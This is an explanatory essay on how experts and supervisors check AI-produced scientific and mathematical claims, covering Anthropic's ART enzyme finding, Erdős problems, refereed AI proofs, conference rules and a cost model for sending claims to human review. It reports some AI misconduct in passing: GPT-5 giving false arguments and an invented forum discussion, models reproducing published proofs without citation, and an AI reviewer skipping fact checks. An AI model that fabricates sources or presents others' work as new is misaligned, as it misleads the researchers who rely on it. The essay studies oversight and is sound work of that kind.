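In September 2026 Anthropic announced a result that its new biology laboratory had reached by combining an AI search with a few experiments. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues) describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review, according to *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026).

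One AI agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme's gene in a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. The layout resembles that of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for gene editing. Anthropic named the new system ART. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that human scientists did all the laboratory work. The technical report's six authors all work for Anthropic.

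| Claim | Evidence so far | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| The repeats sit beside the enzyme's gene | Existing DNA sequences | Claude |
| The repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs | A laboratory test | Anthropic's scientists |
| These make up as much as 8% of a phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection | Published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage | Other researchers collected the data, and Anthropic's team analysed them with Claude |
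| The enzyme is active | None | Nobody yet |
| The enzyme acts on these RNAs | None | Nobody yet |
| The system does something useful for the phage | None that identifies its function | Nobody yet |

The claim that ART is new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years without publishing the work. A literature search could not have found it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team had shared its research with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no published description of ART. Bot Mutiny found no evidence that would settle how Claude noticed the system.

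Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that the system's function is still unknown. The enzyme may copy the short RNAs into DNA, or the RNAs may have a separate function while the enzyme copies something else or nothing at all. The results so far fit both possibilities. A biochemist could begin to distinguish them by mixing the purified enzyme with the RNAs and looking for DNA copies. If none appeared, the enzyme might still be active inside an infected cell, where it may need the protein that its neighbouring gene encodes.

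## Judgements left to experts, and how reliable they are

A biochemist can test whether ART's enzyme copies its neighbouring RNAs, but no experiment can show that the discovery is important. A rival team with unpublished work can also dispute that it is new. People ask experts to judge both importance and novelty. They also ask experts what an author meant by an ambiguous claim, and whether a written argument is correct when nobody has formalised it.

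### Four judgements and who could make them

| Judgement | What AI could take over, given evidence that it is reliable | What a person still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading did the author mean? | Listing the readings and predicting the author's answer | Which reading to put forward and defend |
| Is the result new? | Searching for earlier versions | How different a result must be to count as new |
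| Does it matter? | Predicting who will use it | Which uses and insights are worth most |
| Is the argument right? | All of it | Whether to rely on the verdict |

An author is usually the best person to ask what they meant. But Paul Erdős, who posed thousands of mathematical problems and stated some of them ambiguously, died in 1996. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each problem for his website, erdosproblems.com. An AI system that had read all of Erdős's papers might guess his meaning as well as Bloom can. But Bloom also decides which version to list, and he is responsible for that decision if the version turns out to be trivial.

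Judging a result's importance is partly a forecast of what it will lead to and partly a matter of values. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture, which supported his judgement. An AI system could learn to make such forecasts, and anyone could check them after a few years. But checking forecasts can't settle how much a new idea in geometry is worth compared with a faster algorithm, and a funder who lets an AI system decide is choosing to adopt the system's values.

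Whether an argument is right involves no such choice. If an AI system finds more errors than referees do in fair tests, and raises no more false alarms, it should do the checking. Someone must still be accountable for relying on it, but accountability doesn't make a person better at finding errors. The unit distance problem also shows that experts who misjudged a conjecture can still judge a proof well, since mathematicians had generally believed that Erdős was right.

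### The "solved" Erdős problems of October 2025

In October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of Problem 339 from Bloom's website, which listed the problem as open. The model found a published solution on the first attempt. Scientific American reports that Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

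According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. The Decoder points out that "found solutions" was ambiguous, because it could mean working out solutions or locating them in a library. "Open" was misleading too, because on Bloom's site it meant only that he did not know of a solution.

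The searches were still useful. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Sawhney and Sellke explain why people had missed the solutions. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations. The paper that solves Problem 515 uses different vocabulary and mentions neither Erdős nor his problem. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German.

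Problem 750 shows why judging novelty requires a standard. It concerns a certain kind of infinite graph (points, some of them joined by lines) in which any *m* points include almost *m*/2 with no two joined. A 1982 paper constructs graphs in which any *m* points include at least (1 − *ε*)*m* that can be split into two groups with no lines inside either. The larger group has at least (1 − *ε*)*m*/2 points, which partly answers the problem. GPT-5 derived this result from the paper, which did not state it, but few mathematicians would call it new because the derivation takes one line.

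Experts can also mistake an old proof for a new one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, including an invented forum discussion, the model produced an elegant proof of a lower bound. They found a construction that matched the bound and thought they had solved the problem. They then learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer almost three years earlier, with an identical proof of the lower bound. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro whether anything was known about the question, it named Alon's paper. A supervisor should run a separate literature search, because a model may reproduce a published proof without citing it.

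People kept mistaking solved problems for open ones. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge student, announced that an AI model had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős himself had resolved it in 1977. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). Even *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated benchmark of open problems, had to drop one whose answer was already in print.

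A public register of AI work on Erdős problems gives some idea of how common this is. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 solutions that AI systems produced with little human help and for which nobody has identified comparable earlier work. For another 24, somebody found comparable work afterwards. So about 30% of these 81 apparently new solutions had a precedent, though "comparable" work may be less than a full solution. The share will rise if people find precedents for any of the rest.

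Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, ran Google's model on 700 problems that Bloom listed as open. They report progress on 13, with five seemingly new solutions and eight that were already in the literature. *From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix proofs with search results and some of the 700 problems were not really open.

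Bloom, Terence Tao and others now post failed searches on the website. Sawhney and Sellke call these a "soft certificate" that no solution is in print. Suppose 30% of apparently new solutions have a precedent and a search finds 80% of the precedents. After a failed search, the chance of a precedent falls to

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%.

A second search with a similar model would lower this much less, because it would probably miss the same papers.

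A problem's age is a poor guide to its difficulty, since it may have stayed open for 50 years simply because nobody tried to solve it. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's warning that many of the easier Erdős problems have never had serious attention.

### How thirty referees graded 39 AI proofs

The First Proof project tests AI systems on research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In the second round, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave ten problems to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three programs that academic teams had built around commercial models. One program failed on one problem for technical reasons, which left 39 solutions. About thirty specialists refereed them, with two or three reading each solution without knowing which system had written it. The editors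 then gave these verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only matters of style remain | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few easily corrected errors, or poor writing or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

The first two verdicts counted as passes, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. One of the flawless proofs used a different method from the human proof and established a stronger intermediate result.

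The editors told referees to call revisions minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the problem without needing to check the correction, and major otherwise. This makes the grade partly a judgement about other people. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. One solution to Problem 7 therefore passed although the referees agreed it was not fit to publish. Two of the passing solutions to Problem 2 closely followed a paper by Richard Schwartz, down to its labels, without citing it. The editors wrote that a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately for this.

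The editors' summaries describe no case where one referee passed a solution and another failed it. The referees disagreed mostly about how bad a failed proof was. The central step of one solution to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" supposedly in the literature, but one cited source proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, but the editors rejected the solution. One referee placed a solution to Problem 10 between major revisions and rejection because its strategy worked but it did not prove the main technical result.

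A referee found a step unclear in a solution to Problem 2, but further analysis showed that the step follows immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

This agreement is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. The referees met in person and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, so their reports were not fully independent. At least some of them knew the human solution, which nobody has for a new result. Many of the rejected solutions were also easy to reject, because they were attempts to prove something false or were explicitly incomplete. One solution to Problem 5 was harder to judge, because it cited a theorem as if it held for every starting point, when it holds only for almost every one, and the whole argument depended on the difference. The editors thought that a non-specialist would struggle to find this error.

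Referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems proved routine steps in great detail but gave little detail on the hardest one, often using a phrase such as "standard arguments" or citing a source that did not contain the result. One solution to Problem 4 cited an earlier paper for a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. A reader with little time should therefore start with the hardest step and check every source it cites.

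### The audit of OpenAI's ten proofs

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results, each with a Lean proof. People had prepared the manuscripts, which have one chapter for each result, with the model's help. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 assessments of these manuscripts and reports no surviving confirmed error in any principal result.

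Their audit distinguishes between the formal theorem that Lean checked, the theorem published in the manuscript, and the advertised achievement. Deciding whether the formal theorem is faithful to the published one requires judging what each means. Whether the published theorem justifies the advertised achievement depends on earlier work, novelty and significance, which Lean can't check. Chapter 5, for example, proves new lower bounds on the work needed to compute a quantity called the permanent. The chapter's three assessments found no error in the proofs but recommended crediting earlier work more carefully, because the general methods were already known and only the constructions specific to the permanent were new.

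In Chapter 6, it was the reviewer who made the mistake. The chapter concerns players who face *n* rounds of a game. Suppose they have won every round in some set *D*, an event written *W<sub>D</sub>*. The manuscript assumes that

(1 / (*n* − |*D*|)) Σ<sub>*i* ∉ *D*</sub> P(*W̅<sub>i</sub>* | *W<sub>D</sub>*) > *δ*,

where *W̅<sub>i</sub>* means that they lose round *i*. In words, their average chance of losing a remaining round is above *δ*. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar over *W*, which changed "lose" to "win". If the players lose each remaining round 5% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, the real condition is false, but the altered one is true. The reviewer objected that the argument had a sign the wrong way round, which was a reasonable criticism of the altered formula. The reviewer withdrew the objection after someone checked the typeset page.

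As with the Navier-Stokes lemma, the Lean proof could not settle a dispute about the written argument. The reviewer needed to check the original formula, and anyone who uses an AI system to referee PDFs should do the same before reporting a wrong sign or symbol.

Chapter 8 determines the largest possible volume of certain convex bodies. One of its two assessments recommended minor revisions. The other recommended major revisions because the analytic steps were too compressed for a reader to verify independently. Neither found an error. Sienicki and Sienicki label the chapter "verification incomplete" and refuse to average the recommendations, since an average would hide that somebody still has to check those steps. Later work on which bodies reach the maximum volume does not help with that check, because it addresses a different question.

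Other mathematicians' work supports some of the results more directly. Chapter 7 is about finding the point in an *n*-dimensional lattice (a regular grid) that is closest to a given point. OpenAI showed that getting within a factor of *n*<sup>1/400</sup> of the shortest distance is hard. Another researcher, Song, then showed that even getting within a factor of about *n*<sup>1/8</sup> is hard. In 100 million dimensions, these factors are about 1.05 and 10. Getting within a factor of 1.05 is at least as hard as getting within a factor of 10, so Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions.

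Chapter 4 has narrower independent support. OpenAI disproved Alain Connes's conjecture that certain groups are determined by algebras built from them, and gave an infinite family of counterexamples. Zhou independently found one pair of groups that also disproves the conjecture. This confirms the advertised result, that the conjecture is false, but not OpenAI's stronger theorem about an infinite family.

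The audit is weaker evidence than "18 assessments" suggests. The 18 documents did not come from 18 independent reviewers, and Chapters 4, 6 and 9 had only one assessment each. Some reviewers checked individual constants, but others looked mainly at the structure of the argument, and a shallow review can miss errors. Sienicki and Sienicki organised the project and helped to write the reviews, and they used generative AI to write and check their article. The Lean proofs are much stronger evidence that the main theorems are true. The audit is more useful for showing which written arguments and claims of credit still need work.

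### Rules that ration expert attention

Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will read. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, has adopted new rules for 2027 partly for this reason. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* lists three concerns: too many papers, too many mediocre ones, and speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own results.

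STOC allows each person to author at most five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, and STOC's *Call for Papers* requires every listed author to be human. Authors and reviewers may both use AI models if they disclose it. Each paper needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video may not correct an error or supply a missing proof. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

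The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, compared with about 800 in each of the two previous years. The public list for STOC shows 1,665. If three of the 99 committee members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read. The total might have been higher without the limit, under which it would take at least 145 authors to submit a release like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. But the limit can't stop a thousand newcomers from submitting one paper each. ICLR, a machine learning conference, allowed established authors up to 20 papers and people who had never published at a major conference in the field only one. That protects reviewers better, but a new student with two good results can submit only one of them.

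In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) proposes separate tracks instead of one rule for all papers. He expects AI tools to produce conference-quality work almost entirely by themselves more often.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is broader and relies on persuasion. A working group of mathematicians, computer scientists and scholars of mathematics wrote it, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. It holds human authors responsible for the correctness of AI-generated arguments and for citing earlier work. It also suggests that professional organisations could require a human description of the central argument, or a formal proof where appropriate.

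The declaration reserves both credit and responsibility for people. OpenAI takes responsibility for the correctness of its ten results but credits the arguments to its model, because claiming human authorship would misrepresent how they arose. Separating the two is sensible because a person can vouch for a proof without having thought of it.

### Should acceptance depend on understanding?

The Leiden working group values proofs for explaining why a theorem is true as well as for making it certain. In a Hacker News discussion of the declaration, a reader quoted the mathematician William Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates the difference between certainty and understanding, since Kevin Buzzard learned essentially nothing new from it.

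Understanding also has practical value. First Proof's Problem 3 was to find the probabilities *p* for which a certain inequality about weighted sums of random events holds. One AI system correctly proved it for values such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, using a criterion that was a disguised case of a known conjecture. The system missed this connection, which would have let it use a published theorem to prove the inequality for every *p* up to 10<sup>−46</sup>. People who understand a proof can also reuse it. Mathematicians soon adapted the mechanism in Chapter 3 of OpenAI's results to construct new examples in two separate papers.

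AI systems may eventually do much of this too. Zhou used an AI model to find the pair of groups that disproves Connes's conjecture. Even so, people need to understand a field well enough to decide which questions are worth asking, and they may lose that ability if they stop working through proofs. Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries because he sees no point now that AI can solve them.

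None of this shows that authors should understand a result before publishing it. A correct proof that an encryption method is weak matters to everyone who uses the method, even if nobody can explain the proof yet. Publishing a result can also help people understand it. After OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, researchers found simpler proofs within days.

A video is also an imperfect test of understanding. An author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. A recording also can't show whether the author can answer questions, which was one of STOC's worries. Someone who understands a proof may still explain it poorly on video, although STOC considers requests for exceptions.

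STOC's rule is easier to defend as a way of choosing speakers than as a way of judging theorems. A conference has a limited number of talks, so it is reasonable to give them to people who can discuss their work. A library of established results doesn't have that limit, so it can accept a theorem that has a faithful statement and a sound proof, and mark it as not yet explained.

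## Deciding which claims to send to a person

Experts can't check every claim that AI systems produce, so a supervisor has to choose which ones are worth their time. Once a claim has passed the strongest automatic check that suits it, the supervisor can accept it or pay for a review first. The better choice is the one with the lower expected loss.

### The escalation rule

Let *p* be the chance, after the machine checks, that the claim is right, and *L* the loss from accepting a false claim. The expected loss from accepting the claim without review is then (1 − *p*)*L*.

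A review costs *h*, and the reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. If the claim is false, the reviewer misses the error with probability *m*, and the supervisor still loses *L*. If the claim is right, the reviewer rejects it with probability *f*, and the supervisor loses its value, *G*. The expected loss with a review is therefore

*h* + (1 − *p*)*mL* + *pfG*.

Review pays when this is less than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to

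(1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*L* > *h* + *pfG*.

The left side is the average loss the review prevents. The right side is the resources the review uses, plus the value lost when it rejects correct claims.

Suppose *p* = 0.98, *m* = 0.3, *L* = 1,000, *h* = 5, *f* = 0.05 and *G* = 20, with losses measured in hours of work. The left side is 0.02 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 14 and the right side is 5 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.98, so the supervisor should send the claim for review. If the reviewer misses 90% of the errors instead of 30%, the left side falls to 2 and review is no longer worthwhile, even though the machine's error rate is the same.

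That doesn't make the claim safe to accept. The supervisor can also leave it unused, which loses *pG*, or 19.6 hours on average:

| Choice | Expected loss if *m* = 0.3 | Expected loss if *m* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without review | 20 | 20 |
| Review | 11.98 | 23.98 |
| Leave unused | 19.6 | 19.6 |

With the weaker reviewer, leaving the claim unused is slightly better than accepting it.

The probability *m* applies only to errors that the machine checks missed. A referee who finds 70% of the errors in ordinary manuscripts may find far fewer of these, because the machine checks have already removed the easy ones.

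### Different losses, queues and careless reviewers

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) applies a similar rule to a program that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. Its example weights a missed warm day 100 times as heavily as a review, and a false alarm three times as heavily. If reviewers never err, "cool" and "warm" predictions therefore need different thresholds for review. A person should check a "cool" prediction when it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a "warm" prediction only when that chance is above a third.

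When there are more claims than reviewers can handle, Yu and colleagues rank them by expected saving, which is the left side of the rule minus the right. This order can differ a lot from ranking by uncertainty. With the other numbers as above, reviewing a claim with *p* = 0.99 and *L* = 10,000 saves about 64 hours on average, while reviewing one with *p* = 0.80 and *L* = 100 saves about 8, so the more reliable claim should go to the reviewer first.

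A long queue also raises *h*, because each review delays the ones after it. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds this delay to the reviewer's own time, so a busy expert should see only claims with a higher risk of error.

Reviewers may also check less carefully when they expect few errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer could spend three minutes looking up each fact in a draft, or risk losing ten hours to an error that got through. When the prompt gave a 2% error rate, the reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of them. Skipping the checks at 2% was sensible given those times, and the test isn't direct evidence about people. But it shows how *m* can rise as *p* rises, so a value of *m* measured on error-filled drafts may be too low for nearly perfect ones.

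### Calibration and abstention

Many AI systems can report their confidence in a claim, which can be used to estimate *p* for the rule. A system is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 98% of the claims to which it gives 98% confidence are right. Suppose a system reports 99.5% for claims that are right only 95% of the time. The rule then gives a benefit of 3.5 hours for review and recommends acceptance. The true benefit is 35 hours, so each skipped review wastes about 29 hours on average. A system that reports too little confidence causes unnecessary reviews. For a simpler rule with a fixed penalty for escalation, *Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that a constant bias in confidence, in either direction, raises the average loss.

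A supervisor needs more than calibrated confidence scores to decide which claims to review. A system that gives every claim 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated if 90% of the claims are right, but the wrong claims have the same score as the right ones.

The same distinction matters when a system *abstains*, giving no verdict and leaving the claim to someone else. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false and the system abstains on 200. If those 200 include 80 of the false claims, only 2.5% of the remaining 800 are false. If it abstains at random, about 10% of the remaining claims are still false, and reviewers have to read 200 claims that are no more likely to be false than the rest.

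### Why *p* is hard to know for unfamiliar claims

A supervisor can estimate *p* from similar claims that someone has since settled. If 196 of 200 such claims were right, the best estimate is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95.0% to 99.5%. In the worked example, review could therefore save anywhere from 4 to 35 hours, while the review itself takes about 6. Even with 200 settled claims, the supervisor can't tell whether review saves more time than it takes, and a new kind of claim may have no settled examples.

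The system's own confidence may not help decide which claims to send either. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a language model that answered 500 questions from each of three medical tests. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 78% of the time on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 89% of the time on a broader test, but only 51% of the time on specialist questions, where chance would give 50%. Letting the model consult retrieved documents raised its accuracy on the specialist questions, where its confidence was least informative, from 14.8% to 26.0%, but made little difference on the others.

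Five larger models scored between 41% and 61% on the same measure for specialist questions. Two of them were also close to chance on the licensing exam, but they had answered more than 90% of its 200 questions correctly, so there were few wrong answers to judge from. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains models to report their confidence more accurately, also found calibration difficult on subjects outside the training data.

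If a model gets only 15% of specialist questions right, a supervisor can tell that all its specialist answers need checking, even without knowing which are wrong. It is harder to notice when the questions have changed. Yu and colleagues added a fallback that raises the estimated risk whenever the data look unlike the program's training data. At ten other river stations, it flagged every day for review. This was the cheapest policy tested at eight of the ten, but only if reviewers never erred and had time for every case.

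### Searching further only when support is uncertain

When a program is unsure about a claim, it can save people's time by looking for more evidence before asking them to check it. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod and Erk, 2026) describes a program that splits a claim into facts of at most 25 words and finds the best-matching passage for each in a given document. A small model then estimates the probability that the passage supports the fact. The program labels the fact as supported if the score is at least 0.80 and as refuted if it is at most 0.25. Between those values, it searches trusted sites such as PubMed and scores the fact again with the new evidence. If the new sources conflict with the original document, it abstains.

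Most facts didn't need a search. On 300 biomedical claims, the searches raised the program's F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of its positive verdicts, from 62.0% to 66.7%. Splitting the claims into facts helped slightly more.

The thresholds come from an earlier study of where the model's scores were most ambiguous, and they don't account for how much harm an error would do. A supervisor who would lose 1,000 hours by accepting a false claim should not stop searching at 0.80. The program also never searches when the small model is confidently wrong, and DEEPSCIVERIFY has the same weakness. A score below 0.25 may mean only that the document doesn't discuss the fact, in which case "refuted" is the wrong label.

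### When several models make the same mistake

A supervisor can also raise *p* by asking several models to check a claim and accepting it if they all approve. Suppose that 90% of claims are right before this check, and that each model approves 95% of right claims and 20% of false ones. One approval raises *p* to 97.7%. Three approvals raise it to 99.9% if the models err independently, and the benefit of review in the worked example falls to less than an hour. But if the three models always make the same mistakes, *p* is still 97.7% and the benefit is 16 hours. A supervisor who wrongly assumes that the models err independently will therefore skip a review whose benefit far exceeds the time it takes.

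Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this dependence by asking nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that *k* models are worth is roughly

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With *k* = 9 and *ρ* = 0.39, the result is about 2.2. However many similar models someone added, the total could not exceed 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent voting would predict. The correct answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' "errors" may have been defensible readings.

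More accurate models don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI which of two responses was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent models would be. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had found that models from the same developer share more errors, but in Hossain and colleagues' test, choosing models from different companies made almost no difference. Adding five weaker models to six strong ones roughly doubled the effective number of independent votes, but a majority vote of the three strongest models alone was still slightly more accurate.

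A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

Disagreement between models is still a good reason to send a claim to a person. When models agree, a different kind of check is more useful than another model's vote. For example, *JuryProbe* (2026) describes a system that estimates when the models on a panel are likely to make the same mistake, then checks the claims the panel accepted against sources.

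### Combining people with AI

A person can also be a more independent check than another model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's model Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of runs that agreed with the majority served as its confidence. The researchers kept its verdict when confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several people recruited online:

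| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people | 89.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its evidence | 91.3% |

The people handled only 280 sentences and were right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the AI. The combination worked because people did better than the AI on the sentences where confidence was low. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, which may slightly inflate the result.

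They also compared ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. If we treat the AI's verdict as the claim under review, their results give *m* and *f* for an individual rater. Without help, raters failed to correct 38.5% of the AI's wrong verdicts and rejected 28.7% of its correct ones. When the only help was search results and quotations, these rates fell to 36.0% and 20.7%. The evidence therefore mainly reduced how often people rejected correct verdicts.

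Raters relied too much on the AI's verdict when they also saw its reasoning or confidence. Those who saw the verdict, evidence and reasoning rejected only about 14% of right verdicts, but they missed significantly more of the wrong ones than raters without help. Showing the verdict alone did not clearly cause overreliance. After raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the verdict with reasoning and confidence made them do worse than with no help. Practice may also explain some of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, since people from earlier rounds could take part again.

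Later studies by overlapping teams found much smaller gains on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) reported accuracy only 0.4 percentage points higher than AI alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) used 3,957 questions about AI safety, facts and reasoning. People answered 62.5% correctly and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%, but the best rules for choosing between human and AI answers averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration but didn't reliably make them better at identifying errors.

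When AI helped people, their errors were also more like the AI's. On questions that Sonnet had answered wrongly, groups of three raters were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing its three most likely answers with reasons, so *m* rose from 63% to 79%. In the worked example, that rise would cut the benefit of review from 7.3 hours to 4.1, less than the 5 hours the review takes. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused the change, and none of these studies used specialists as reviewers. Neither follow-up tested showing evidence without answers, so that remains the most promising kind of help. A supervisor should hide the AI's verdict until the reviewer has made a judgement.

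### Random audits

Any rule based on confidence will miss errors the system is confident about. To estimate how many false claims get through, a supervisor can have people thoroughly check a random sample of the accepted claims. If a fraction *r* of accepted claims contain errors that these people can detect, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − *r*)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 1%, so finding no errors in 300 claims gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the rate of detectable errors.

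The audit also helps the supervisor apply the escalation rule, whose left side is *L* times the rate of detectable errors, (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*). If the auditors are as good as the usual reviewers, the supervisor can estimate the benefit of review without knowing *p* or *m* separately. In the worked example, after 300 clean claims, the supervisor can conclude that the benefit is at most about 10 hours, which could still be more than the 6 hours that review takes. The supervisor would need about 500 clean claims to justify stopping routine review.

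These bounds apply only to the sample's overall mix of claims, not to each kind of claim in it. If 5% of the accepted claims concern drug treatments, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them, and finding no errors in those 15 is still consistent with an error rate as high as 18%. A supervisor who would lose much more from a mistake about a drug than from other mistakes should audit the drug claims separately.

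An audit that finds no errors is much weaker evidence about errors the auditors can't detect. If they miss 90% of errors, a 1% upper bound on the rate of detectable errors becomes a bound of about 10% on all errors, so up to 1,000 of 10,000 accepted claims could be false.

To estimate how many errors auditors miss, the supervisor needs claims whose truth is known in some other way. The supervisor can plant errors in the sample and count how many the auditors find. This may overestimate the auditors' accuracy, because planted errors can be easier to spot than those that survived the machine checks. A slower method is to wait for new experiments to settle some of the claims, then check which false ones the auditors had passed.

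## Oversight when the system checks better than its supervisors

A random audit reveals only the errors that auditors can detect. This limit matters more once an AI system is better at finding errors than the people who audit it, which is already true for some kinds of claims.

### Where AI already out-verifies people

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, compared AI models with human experts at finding errors in long written solutions. Other experts had recorded what was wrong with each flawed solution. The table shows how often a checker named the right error:

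| Material | Best AI model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Answers about US law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Answers about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Answers about Lojban, an invented language | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Only those arguments that reach the right verdict for wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

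The human figure for the medical exam comes from a single clinician, and several clinicians together might have done better. In surgery, where three clinicians decided by majority vote, people and AI did about equally well. The law set was very small. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones probably do better.

Both people and AI did worst on arguments that reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. These errors are harder to catch because checkers can't infer them from a wrong conclusion. Some models could also detect that a solution was flawed but couldn't identify the flaw. A supervisor should therefore ask an AI checker to identify the error as well as judge whether the work is correct.

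AI systems are much weaker at judging what a result means and whether it matters. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work and grades them by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met that standard on any task. In research tasks they struggled to identify the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

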